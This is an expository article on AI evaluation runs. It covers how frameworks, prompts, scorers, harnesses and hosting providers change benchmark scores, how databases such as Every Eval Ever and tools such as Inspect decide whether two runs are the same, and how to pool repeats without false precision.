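# Identity of AI evaluation runs and the reporting of planned and executed protocols

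## What an evaluation run consists of

An AI evaluation run is one execution of a test on one AI system, at one time and under one set of conditions. Companies that build AI models, university groups and government institutes carry out these runs to measure what a system can do or how it behaves, and they publish the results as scores, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Other people compare the scores to learn whether a new model beats an old one, or whether an outside tester confirms a developer's figure. Such comparisons rely on the runs being alike in relevant respects and on the evaluators having done what they reported.

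A case from 2023 shows how the first assumption can fail. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed that Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored far lower there on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's blog post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains the difference by comparing the same models' MMLU scores under three evaluation frameworks. An evaluation framework is software that loads the questions, queries the model, scores the outputs and writes logs. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with HELM, from Stanford University, 63.6% with the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

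The prompts differed only slightly. Two frameworks opened with a line naming the subject and lm-eval did not; lm-eval put the word "Choices" before the options. The larger difference lay in how each framework decided what the model had answered. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The Berkeley code looked at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D alone and took the highest, even if the model gave some other word a higher probability than all four. HELM let the model produce its next token and marked the answer wrong unless that token was the correct letter. The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

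log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

Under this rule, the wording of each option affects the result, so a model that would pick the right letter can still be marked wrong.

| Model | HELM | Original code | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

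The order in which models rank on MMLU can depend on the evaluation framework. In Hugging Face's figures above, given in percent, Falcon 40B ranks below both LLaMA models under HELM and the original code, but above both under lm-eval. GPT-NeoX 20B did little better than guessing (25%) on two frameworks and scored at least seven points higher on the third. These results refute an argument made in the forum thread where users raised the problem, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. One participant there argued that the absolute number hardly mattered because every model on the leaderboard got the same prompt, so their order would stay the same.

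Contributors to lm-eval soon changed its code to match the original, but the problem persisted. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three of them gave between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth looked for the answer letter at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put it, and gave 21.1%. A similar comparison showed a gap of 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 points on a Mistral model. These are single experiments on three models, so the sizes of the gaps do not generalise, but they rule out a fixed correction that would convert one kind of MMLU score into another.

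### From model to record

A run begins with the choice of a model and a serving route, meaning the provider, endpoint, software and settings through which the evaluator reaches the model. An evaluator who holds the weights can run an exact checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. With a hosted model, the evaluator requests a model by name, and the provider decides which checkpoint to serve under that name. *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of translating text into the logic language Datalog, stored the model identifier returned with each answer. Its harness requested "deepseek-v4-flash", and all 3,264 replies were labelled "deepseek-flash". Such a log can reveal that the provider later changed the model served under a name, but it cannot restore the old checkpoint. Context length (how much text the model can take in) and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) can also vary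 between providers of the same model. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to document the provider.

The framework then loads all or a sample of the items (the individual questions or tasks) and builds a prompt around each. For MMLU, it usually places five solved examples before the question. Verma kept the five examples and the 1,000 questions fixed, changed only the order of the examples, and found that the accuracy of a smaller Qwen3 model ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orders. The engineer who implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper wrote in *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported* that adding the examples made some prompts so long that their beginnings were cut off, so scores depended on the model's context length.

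What happens next depends on the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let a model carry out a task. (lm-eval is an evaluation framework, despite the word "harness" in its full name.) The harness does almost nothing for a multiple-choice question, but it can determine the result for an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with tools. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared database of evaluation results, lists scores on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computations. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and its predecessor Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. In the CORE-Agent harness, the order reversed, with Opus 4.5 scoring 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scoring 51.1%.

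Each attempt by the system at one item is a trial. Models usually generate tokens with some randomness, so evaluators often run several trials per item. The International Network warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove that randomness, for instance because providers process requests in batches. A trial also has a budget of tokens, time or money. When Verma gave a Qwen3 model 1,319 school mathematics problems, it got 0.08% right with a limit of 8 tokens per answer, which cut off every response, and 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

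A scorer, which may be a fixed rule, a program or another model acting as judge, turns each output into a score. Verma applied three rules for finding the final answer to the same fixed set of model answers. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, partly because it picked up numbers from the middle of the working. The choice of rule alone therefore changed the result by about 36 points. Nobody checked the three rules against human labels, so the experiment does not establish which figure is right.

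Aggregation combines the trial scores into a headline figure. If a system solves an item on one trial out of five, the item scores 0.2 under the mean over trials, 0 under a majority rule, and 1 under pass@5, which credits an item if any of five attempts succeeds. All three rules are legitimate. The mean measures typical performance, the majority rule measures dependable performance, and pass@5 measures what a user could get by trying repeatedly.

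Finally, the framework writes logs, which are the source of a record, the stored description of a run and its results. Frameworks differ in what they log. Batzner and colleagues describe the logs of Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, as holding the task, dataset, package versions, generation settings and per-item traces together. HELM spreads similar information over several files, and lm-eval stores individual outputs only if the evaluator enables this. People may then copy the score into a paper, and from the paper into a leaderboard. The run then has three records, and the later ones usually contain less detail.

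The configuration consists of all the settings along this path: model, serving, harness, items, prompts, budget, scorer and software versions. Evaluators can write down the procedure before they start, as a planned protocol. The executed protocol is the procedure they then carry out.

### What "the same" can mean

Someone who calls two results "the same" may mean that both records describe one execution, that two executions used the same configuration, or that the configurations differed in ways that don't matter for the claim being made.

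Two records of an evaluation may describe the same run. A reader who takes a leaderboard entry and the paper it came from for two runs will wrongly believe that an independent test confirmed the score. Dates are of limited help in identifying such duplicates. The format that Batzner and colleagues propose has separate fields for when the evaluation ran and when someone created the record, but only the second is required, because many published results do not include the run date. Two records may therefore describe the same run even if they were created a month apart. Identical scores do not settle the question either, since separate runs can produce the same score.

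It is harder to tell whether two executions used the same configuration, because the recorded settings can match when the actual ones differ. Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM test in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item, using the same recipe and the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Both runs drew 1,000 examples with matching identification numbers, but they had no examples in common. A data-processing library had changed the order of its rows between versions, so the same seed picked different products. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a work on auditing AI agents, treats each seed as a separate run and reports any extra seed as an additional run. It still compares runs under different policies, provided that the model, prompt, tools, body of documents and task identifiers match.

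Whether a difference between configurations matters depends on the claim, so a list of settings can't decide it alone. HELM and the original MMLU code are different configurations, but their scores for LLaMA 65B are within 0.1 points of each other, so either can be used to check whether it beats Falcon 40B. Verma's three workable ways of scoring MMLU gave results 2 points apart. That difference doesn't affect the claim that the model answers about three quarters of the questions correctly, but it is too large for ranking two models separated by one point.

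Some claims call for configurations that differ between models. The International Network holds that scoring should always be comparable, but that how closely prompts and settings must match depends on the goal. If the claim concerns the best that each model can do, a fixed prompt may suit one model and hide the ability of another, so evaluators have reason to adjust the prompt for each model, a practice known as elicitation. The same adjustment would invalidate a comparison of how models respond to a particular prompt.

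### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Measurement science has long had terms for these distinctions, defined in an international vocabulary from the JCGM, a joint committee of standards bodies. Under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and measurements are repeated over a short time. A note adds that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set. Reproducibility conditions can include different locations, operators, measuring systems and even procedures, and a specification should state what changed and what did not. Repeatability and reproducibility are the precision of the measurements under each set of conditions. Both are matters of degree, so they suit AI scores better than a verdict of "reproduced" or "failed".

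Computer scientists define repeatability, reproducibility and replicability somewhat differently. In *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result using the original authors' materials, and replicability means that an independent group gets the same result using materials it developed entirely on its own. Older papers may use "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round, because ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to agree with other fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*).

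By these definitions, a laboratory repeats a run when it executes its own configuration again, and a second laboratory reproduces the run when it uses the first one's code, items and prompts. Replication tests the finding with a new design. In the LLaMA case, participants in the forum thread complained that Meta's paper mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them, so outsiders lacked the materials to reproduce the score. Two participants came close to the score using HELM, which was written independently, so their work was nearer to replication.

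AI research still uses the terms "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reserves "replicability" for cases with the same data, code and model, which is close to what the ACM calls reproducibility. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), repeatability is the similarity among 30 answers to one prompt, and reproducibility is the similarity across five variants of the prompt. Readers have to check which conditions changed in each study, as the JCGM's note on specifications advises.

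Hosted models fit all of these definitions poorly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) tried to repeat software engineering studies and found that its own work met neither of the ACM definitions it had adopted, because the models had changed and the original materials were incomplete. Metrology's category of intermediate precision comes closer. As AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes it, the procedure and the place stay the same, the measurements extend over a long time, and other conditions, including the measuring system, may change. A laboratory that reruns its own test on a hosted model six months later is roughly in that position and should not expect identical text. The political science paper proposes a more reasonable standard, under which a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results, though a single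 rerun can rarely show that.

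## Rules for deciding whether two runs are the same

A database with many thousands of evaluation results needs a rule that a program can apply to decide whether two runs are the same. Some evaluators give every run a random identifier and leave the search for duplicates to whoever analyses the data later. This suits collections that draw on many sources and often lack part of the configuration. Others compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the configuration, and treat runs with equal codes as runs under one condition. This suits a laboratory that controls its own runs, and it lets the laboratory's software skip work it has already done.

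### Random identifiers in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, the shared database that Batzner and colleagues introduced, uses random identifiers. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, about 71% of them from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Most entries therefore depend on what people chose to publish.

A record describes one run of one model in a JSON file, a text file of named fields. The source fields give the organisation behind the result, whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an outside party or the contributor. Other groups of fields cover the model, how the evaluator accessed it, generation settings such as temperature, and the results. Each result entry gives the score, the metric, and whether a lower value is better. A companion file can hold the prompt, output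 and score for every item.

Contributors must describe the source, the evaluation framework, the model and the results, and say when they created the record. They may leave out the generation settings, the provider and the date of the run. If they don't know a setting, they omit it and the record shows it as absent, because a default value would look like one the evaluator had reported.

Batzner and colleagues use "evaluation timestamp" for when the run took place and "retrieved timestamp" for when the record was created. They recommend a readable identifier made from the test name, the model name and the retrieved timestamp. The file name is a UUID (universally unique identifier), a long, randomly generated number.

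Both identifiers belong to the record, although Batzner and colleagues describe the UUID as one per run. If two people import the same leaderboard entry on different days, they create two files with different UUIDs and retrieved timestamps, and nothing in those identifiers links the files. An identifier that the evaluation framework assigns at launch is better for matching records of the same run. Inspect, the framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can print a run identifier when a set of tests starts, according to UK AISI's reference page for the *inspect eval-set* command. If copies of a log keep this identifier, readers can match them to the same run, but a score in a paper's table usually has no such identifier.

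Batzner and colleagues decided against a canonical fingerprint, a single official code for each configuration, because it would assume that a fixed list of settings identifies an evaluation. That assumption is hard to defend for their data, since 98% of the rows do not name the platform that served the model. A database that kept one entry per fingerprint could also hide disagreements. With random identifiers, the conflicting HELM and lm-eval scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU both stay in the database as valid records, and readers can see from the evaluation framework field why they differ.

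Nobody may edit a record after the maintainers accept it, since an edit could invalidate analyses that used the old version. To fix a small mistake, a contributor adds a corrected record. The old record gets a field with the UUID of its replacement, and the new record gets a field that points back to the old one. If a record should never have entered the database, the maintainers mark it as retracted, give a reason and keep the file. If the parties agree on the facts but someone still objects to a record, for instance a developer who complains that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, the maintainers mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one, without ruling on which run is correct. Batzner and colleagues present these procedures as a proposal, because nobody had yet disputed a record. The procedures also depend on analysts reading the marks, since a program that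 only counted files would count a corrected result twice.

Batzner and colleagues admit that this design has a drawback, since it moves the removal of duplicates to the analysis stage. They plan to supply software with common matching rules. Until analysts share such rules, two analysts can use defensible procedures and still count different numbers of runs in the same data.

The program that checks new submissions already has a small matching rule, which flags a record as a likely duplicate when the model, test, metric and evaluator all match, but still accepts it. In the LLaMA case, the different evaluation frameworks also prevent a flag. The rule would flag a genuine repeat run by the same laboratory, and it could miss a copied score if the copy listed the copying website as the evaluator. Neither mistake does much damage because flagged records stay in the database, but the same rule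 would be dangerous in a program that deleted them.

### Matching on a chosen set of fields

Any rule of this kind can be written in the same way. Let F be a set of fields, such as model, provider and prompt. For a run r, write c_f(r) for the value of field f in its configuration. Two runs r and s match under F when

c_f(r) = c_f(s) for every field f in F

Matching is an equivalence relation, which means that every run matches itself, that if r matches s, then s matches r, and that if r matches s and s matches t, then r matches t. It therefore sorts the runs into groups, with each run in exactly one group.

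A program can apply the rule by computing a fingerprint for each run. It writes out the values of the fields in F in a fixed form and passes the text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a code of fixed length. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the chance that two different texts give the same code is negligible. The program can then group runs by sorting their codes, without comparing every pair.

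Adding a field to F can split a group of matching runs but never join two groups, and removing a field does the reverse. All runs match when F is empty, and each run matches only itself when F includes a random identifier, so the design of Every Eval Ever is an extreme case of the same rule.

The right choice of F depends on the claim. An evaluator checking that a program produces the same output twice should include the random seed in F. Someone measuring how much scores vary between seeds should leave it out, because otherwise every repeat would form its own group. F can also include the version of the test. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide to a collection of tests for Inspect, shows a log with a comparability version, a number that changes only when a change to the test could alter its scores. In the guide's example, one run of a test has comparability version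 3 and a later run has version 4, so including this number in F separates them. Using the full version label instead would also separate runs whose tests differ in ways that cannot affect the score.

If F contains needless fields, a laboratory repeats work it has already done, and each group has fewer runs. If F lacks a field that matters, scores from different conditions end up in one average. An analyst can fix needless splits by dropping a field and regrouping the runs, but cannot separate the runs behind an average if only the average was kept. A hash cannot be reversed either, so with a database that stored only fingerprints, an analyst could tell that two configurations differ but not where. It is safer to store every field and compute fingerprints from them when needed.

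Two equal configurations get the same hash only if the program writes them identically. *Actions with Receipts*, which hashes the steps of an agent's run, sorts the field names, standardizes punctuation and the treatment of special characters, and rejects infinite or undefined numbers. Evaluators still have to decide whether a temperature of 0 counts as the same as 0.0, and whether an unset option counts as the same as one set to its default.

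Model names are harder to compare. In Every Eval Ever's list of the most frequently tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Counted as one model, they would be second with 1,214 runs, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. A rule that requires exact matches would treat them as different models because of two hyphens. Software can convert names to a common form, and Batzner and colleagues' software does some of this when it imports Inspect logs. For example, it may replace "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" with the dated name "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" if the log contains it. But a name without a date may cover several versions of a model, so joining the two spellings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would remove a needless split and might still group different versions together.

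### Five records under different rules

The five records below are invented. In each run, an evaluator tested model M on the same 200 questions.

| Run | Model | Provider | Prompt | Log path | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | M | P | v1 | /logs/monday | 71 |
| A2 | M | P | v1 | /logs/tuesday | 73 |
| B | M | Q | v1 | /logs/monday-q | 64 |
| U | M | unknown | v1 | /logs/old | 70 |
| C | M | P | v2 | /logs/new-prompt | 78 |

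Suppose first that "unknown" counts as an ordinary value that matches only itself. Four choices of F then give four different results on the same data.

| Fields in F | Groups | Mean score of each group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| model, provider, prompt, log path | A1; A2; B; U; C | 71; 73; 64; 70; 78 |
| model, provider, prompt | A1 and A2; B; U; C | 72; 64; 70; 78 |
| model, prompt | A1, A2, B and U; C | 69.5; 78 |
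| model | A1, A2, B, U and C | 71.2 |

The log path has no effect on the model's answers. If F includes this field, A1 and A2 look like different conditions, and an analyst searching for repeats finds none. Removing the field puts them in one group with a mean of 72%.

The provider may matter here, since B scored 7 to 9 points lower than A1 and A2. If F omits the provider, B joins the group, and the mean of 69.5% describes neither provider. The same happens if nobody recorded the provider, because F can contain only recorded fields. Removing the prompt from F as well gives a mean of 71.2%, which is close to A1's score but averages over two prompts and at least two providers.

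Run U is harder to group because its provider is unknown and may have been P, Q or some other company. Letting "unknown" match any value, on the grounds that nothing in the record rules out a match, would not sort the runs into groups. A1 would match U because U's provider might be P, and U would match B because U's provider might be Q, but A1 does not match B. Matching would therefore not be transitive, so it would not be an equivalence relation.

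If a program groups the runs anyway, its results will depend on arbitrary design choices. Suppose it reads the records in order and compares each one with only the first record of each existing group. It adds the record to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. If it reads A1, A2, U and B in that order, U joins the runs from P, and the group means are 71.3% and 64%. If it reads B first and U second, U joins the run from Q, and the means are 72% and 67%. The gap between the two providers falls from 7.3 points to 5, although no score has changed. A program that groups all runs linked by a chain of matches would put all four together and report a mean of 69.5%, the same result as if F did not include the provider.

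The LLaMA records could raise the same problem. Batzner and colleagues discuss a contributor who submits a third MMLU score for that model without naming the evaluation framework. If a missing framework were treated as matching any framework, this record would match both the HELM record and the lm-eval record. Their database accepts such a record with a warning, and analysts who need to know the framework can filter it out.

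Treating "unknown" as a separate value restores proper groups, as in the table, but it makes two records with unknown providers match even if their providers differed. In a database where nearly every row lacks the platform, this rule would put most runs of a popular test on one model into the same group. A stricter rule lets a record with a missing field match only itself, which also gives proper groups but leaves many true repeats unmatched. When comparing a single pair, evaluators can answer "same", "different" or "undetermined". Run U is undetermined against both A1 and B, so a laboratory can look for the missing provider in old invoices or logs before it uses the score in a comparison.

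### Fingerprints and manifests in practice

In *Emergi-PersonaOS*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives an AI agent a lasting personality and tested it on dialogue from a television series. They fingerprint individual requests to a model. Two requests have the same fingerprint if they share the same model identifier, task role, input, prompt, schema (the required form of the output) and generation settings. The software may then reuse an earlier result if it passed checks of its structure and content. Failed and replaced results stay on file, with the reason for any replacement.

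Those six ingredients do not include the provider. That did no harm in this study, where all requests went through one interface, but a laboratory that copied the list and used several providers could merge their results. Fu and colleagues also collected three responses at each test point, at temperature 0.2 and without a fixed seed. All six ingredients are the same for the three requests, so if a program reused the first response for the other two, the evaluator would measure no variation. A cache for such an experiment therefore also needs a sample number, or the evaluator has to switch it off for repeated samples.

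A manifest is a machine-readable file that lists the conditions of a run and is kept with its results, which makes it a fuller record than a bare code. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for tests in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. The software writes each run to its own directory, with a snapshot of the full configuration, a table of the judgments, the aggregate results and a versioned metadata file. The metadata include the command that started the run, the judge's prompt, the limits on text length and the versions of the main software packages. Lushtaku and colleagues call this bundle the "unit of record" for a run.

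The directory's name contains the dataset, the two models, the judge, a timestamp, and whether the judge also saw the answers in reverse order. The timestamp distinguishes a repeat from the original run. But the name omits other settings, such as the limits on text length, so two directories whose names differ only in the timestamp are not necessarily repeats. An analyst can check by comparing the configuration files after the runs, and can choose F then.

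JudgeArena also stores the answers that models generate, so a later run may reuse them and redo only the judgments. Its score can then vary because of the judge but not because the models answered differently. A reader who mistakes such a run for a full repeat will underestimate how much scores vary from run to run.

Lushtaku and colleagues overstate when they write that the metadata make every run fully reproducible. JudgeArena can use hosted models as well as models on the evaluator's own machines, and a manifest cannot restore a hosted model that the provider has withdrawn. Verma distinguishes a manifest, which lets someone rerun a test under the intended conditions, from a replay bundle, which supports an attempt to reproduce the exact output. This distinction applies even to local models. A replay bundle adds the order of requests, how the software batched them, the state of its caches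 and random number generators, and an image of the software environment. A manifest is enough for most comparisons of scores.

Verma's own design for a manifest has four layers. The identity layer records the exact versions of the model, the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and the dataset, with hashes of the prompt template and item list. The other three record the software and hardware, the numerical and decoding settings, and the steps that turn outputs into a score. The evaluator creates the manifest at launch and adds hashes of the outputs and scores afterwards. Verma warns that a manifest reconstructed later can miss the condition that changed the result. The book gives only an illustrative example of the format and no software to implement it.

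One of Verma's rules is that an automatic check should fail any run whose manifest names a version that can change, such as "main", a label that usually points to the newest files in a repository. This matters for matching because two runs a month apart can both list "main" and use different models. Fixed version codes in the manifests would show the difference.

### How Inspect reuses earlier logs

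Inspect uses a matching rule to decide whether to run a test again. An eval set is a group of tests that Inspect runs together, such as two tests on each of two models. If some of them fail, the user repeats the same command and Inspect runs only what is missing. *Eval Sets*, UK AISI's documentation page for this feature, describes how Inspect finds the work it has already finished.

Inspect searches for earlier logs only in the log directory that the user names. It matches each task to a log using an identifier that combines the task's name, the model and a hash of arguments. One function may create several tasks, such as one from a file of MMLU questions and another from a file of mathematics questions, and Inspect distinguishes them by the arguments passed to the function. This works only if the programmer has marked the function as a task and passed it ordinary values such as text, numbers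 and lists, because Inspect cannot reliably write out more complicated objects in the same way each time. According to UK AISI's documentation on tasks, a task's description is recorded in the log but does not affect the task's identity. An evaluator can therefore correct a typing error in the description without rerunning the evaluation.

The search covers only the log directory, so the log path acts like a field in F. The same test on the same model in a new directory counts as unfinished work. Inspect Flow, a companion package, can reuse results from other directories. In an example in Meridian Labs' *Flow Store*, a user tests GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and saves the log under "project-1". The user then starts a second project in a new directory with the same test on GPT-4o and GPT-5. If the user has turned on reuse, the software finds the GPT-4o result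 through an index of logs from all directories and runs only GPT-5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Flow* describes adding models or settings without repeating finished work as one of the package's main uses.

Such reuse saves money, but it means an evaluator can't always get a repeat by running the command again. Running it in a finished directory does nothing, and with the index turned on, running it in a new directory may return the old result. A user who wants more data can raise the number of epochs, which are passes through the items. If a set has one epoch and the user asks for three, Inspect runs two more.

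Inspect can also reuse part of a task. If a run stops after 150 of 200 items, it tries to keep the 150 and run the other 50, matching items by their identification numbers. These numbers may come from the dataset, or Inspect may assign them by counting the items in order. Counting fails if someone shuffles the items, because number 17 may then be a different question. Inspect gives a warning and reuses nothing if it detects its own shuffle function, but it doesn't detect shuffling by other means. The same problem occurred in the HELM product test, where the numbers matched even though the products were different. Every Eval Ever guards against it with a hash of each item's text and reference answer, which changes whenever the question changes.

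A resumed task can combine answers from different times. The documentation for UK AISI's evaluation software gives the example of a user who reaches a provider's rate limit and restarts many hours later. If the provider has replaced the model in the meantime, the finished log has one configuration but contains answers from two systems. The software retries a failed task up to ten times and, by default, deletes the logs of failed attempts once the task succeeds. An evaluator who wants to report how many attempts preceded a score should turn this deletion off.

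### Repeats and copies

A repeat has the same configuration as an earlier run, but it is a new run. The model may answer differently the second time, so the score is new evidence about how much results vary. A copied record adds no evidence, because it describes answers that the analyst already has.

Confusing the two leads to false precision. Run A1 in the worked example scored 71% on 200 questions. Treating the questions as independent, its standard error, the typical size of the error due to the choice of questions, is

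√(0.71 × 0.29 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

If an analyst mistakes a copy of A1 for a repeat and pools the two, the formula uses 400 instead of 200 and gives 2.3 points. The result looks more precise even though the copy adds no new responses from the model.

A genuine repeat does not justify that calculation either. A1 and A2 used the same 200 questions, so together they show how the model's answers vary on those questions, but not how it would do on others. *Actions with Receipts* labels each row of results with its task, policy and seed before averaging. It then estimates uncertainty by resampling tasks, and does not count additional seeds as additional tasks. It also reports each seed's result next to the mean.

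Silent pooling can also distort the average. A1 and A2 used provider P, and B used provider Q. The mean of the three runs is 69.3%, while the mean of the two provider averages is 68%. Provider P counts twice in the first figure because the evaluator tested it twice. Eight more runs on P at about the same score would raise the pooled mean above 71%, even though neither provider had changed.

An evaluator may decide whether to repeat a run based on its score. If the evaluator repeats a run only when the first score falls below the model's true average, and then reports the mean of the two, the expected result rises by about a fifth of the standard deviation between runs, assuming normally distributed scores. The bias is modest, but a reader can look for it only if the report gives every run and its score, as in "72%, mean of two runs, 71% and 73%". A score of "72%" with no further detail could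 come from a single run, a planned pair or an attempt to improve a disappointing number.

### A gate before aggregation

An evaluator can build these rules into a gate, a program that checks a set of records before another program averages them. The evaluator first states F and names any field that is supposed to vary, such as the model in a comparison of models. The gate then works in four steps:

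1. It removes retracted and superseded records, and stops if two records share a run identifier.
2. For each field in F, it collects the values from all the records.
3. If any field has more than one value, or a value is missing, it returns no average and lists the field, the values and the runs concerned.
4. If every field agrees, it returns the average together with the number of runs and their separate scores.

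If an evaluator asked for the mean of A1, A2, B and U with model, provider and prompt in F, the gate would return no number. It would list one field, the provider, with the values P for A1 and A2, Q for B, and none for U. The evaluator could then average only A1 and A2, look for U's missing provider, or remove the provider from F and say so in the report. With only an error message or two mismatched fingerprints, the evaluator would have to find the difference by hand.

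Existing tools and procedures contain parts of such a gate. Verma's automatic check stops a run with an incomplete manifest, but it examines only one run at a time. For comparisons, Verma recommends that evaluators list the shared and differing conditions of both runs. They should hold the items, scoring, output limit and decoding fixed, unless one of these is the subject of the study. The prompt belongs in F if every model gets the same one, but not if each model gets its own preferred template. Evaluators need to choose between these explicitly, and Verma wants them to state in the report which kind of test they ran.

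The procedure in *Actions with Receipts* is stricter about changes. If calibration leads to a new prompt, model version or selection of tasks, the procedure requires a new manifest and a fresh run on the reserved test items. It also checks that training and test data have no documents or tasks in common. If they overlap, it reports which kind of identifier collided and invalidates the test results until someone repairs the split. Two sets of records, one of 128 and one of 64, come from different parts of a dataset and are "never pooled", even though the same software produced both.

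Some differences between runs should prompt a review rather than permanently block the comparison. If two runs have different comparability versions, Inspect Evals advises evaluators to look at the changelog and judge whether the changes affect a fair comparison. A gate can support this by letting a named person approve a difference and printing the reason beside the average. Without that option, evaluators under time pressure are likely to remove the field from F for every comparison, including those where it matters.

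The gate checks only the records, so it accepts two runs with the same model name even if the provider changed the model between them, and it rejects two identical runs if one laboratory wrote "GPT-4o" and the other "gpt-4o".

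## Whether the model was the same

Some model names are aliases, which a provider can move to a newer release. Others are dated snapshots, which refer to a single release and should stay the same until the provider withdraws it. In October 2024 OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4o" from a snapshot dated May 2024 to one dated August 2024. An evaluator who sent the same request to "gpt-4o" in September and November therefore tested two models.

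### What a name leaves open

Even a snapshot fixes little more than the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and providers run the same weights in different ways. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models and providers, ran the official weights of several open models on its own machines as a reference, then tested providers' hosted endpoints. Some endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same setting. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a simpler fault with this model. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, did not pass the setting on correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed equally well at all three effort levels.

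Limits on output length also change scores. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest limits got half the reference score or less, because they cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning. Epoch AI found that some providers' real limits were lower than advertised, so an evaluator who requests 64,000 tokens and logs that number may have recorded the wrong limit.

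Providers may also quantise the weights, for instance by storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. They apply a chat template, which converts a conversation into tokens in the exact format the model requires. Epoch AI lists outdated templates among the reasons identical weights score differently. If the model uses tools, the provider's software also has to recognise tool calls in the output. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on 500 tool-calling questions, against 37% for the reference, and Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to how providers parse and format the calls.

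If a request leaves out a setting, the provider fills it in. Epoch AI runs each model at the default temperature of its API, with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). That is a sensible way to test a product as its developer offers it, but when several providers host the same open model, the default temperature can differ between them.

Stating every setting does not solve the problem, because a provider can ignore the settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sent 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 to endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and compared the first 16 tokens of the replies. Six of the 36 endpoints showed no sign of obeying the temperature setting. One provider documented that it adds its own system prompt. In earlier work, the same group found that a model developer's own endpoint applied a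 presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. Evaluators could therefore send identical requests to these endpoints and store identical configurations, but get answers sampled under different rules.

### One open model on 15 providers

Epoch AI measured how much the choice of provider can affect a model's score. It ran GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 four-option questions, and changed only the provider. It averaged four runs per provider. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch AI marked the question wrong.

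The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the resulting chart of 15 providers. Together and Fireworks reached about 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud stayed below 40%. Guessing would give 25%. Random variation in the sampled answers cannot explain a gap of 40 points, since the standard error of one run at 80% is about 3 points. The 80% score is probably close to what the weights can do, because Artificial Analysis' *GLM-4.6 (Reasoning)* separately reports 78.0%.

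Epoch AI found several causes in its tests of GLM-4.6 and other open models:

- Some providers refused requests because the evaluator had sent too many, which happened often with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks when reached through OpenRouter returned empty or truncated replies although the model had not used up its tokens.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised.
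- A few replies took longer than ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Fireworks did well when Epoch AI called it directly, but its replies through OpenRouter had faults. Naming only Fireworks would not have shown which route was used.

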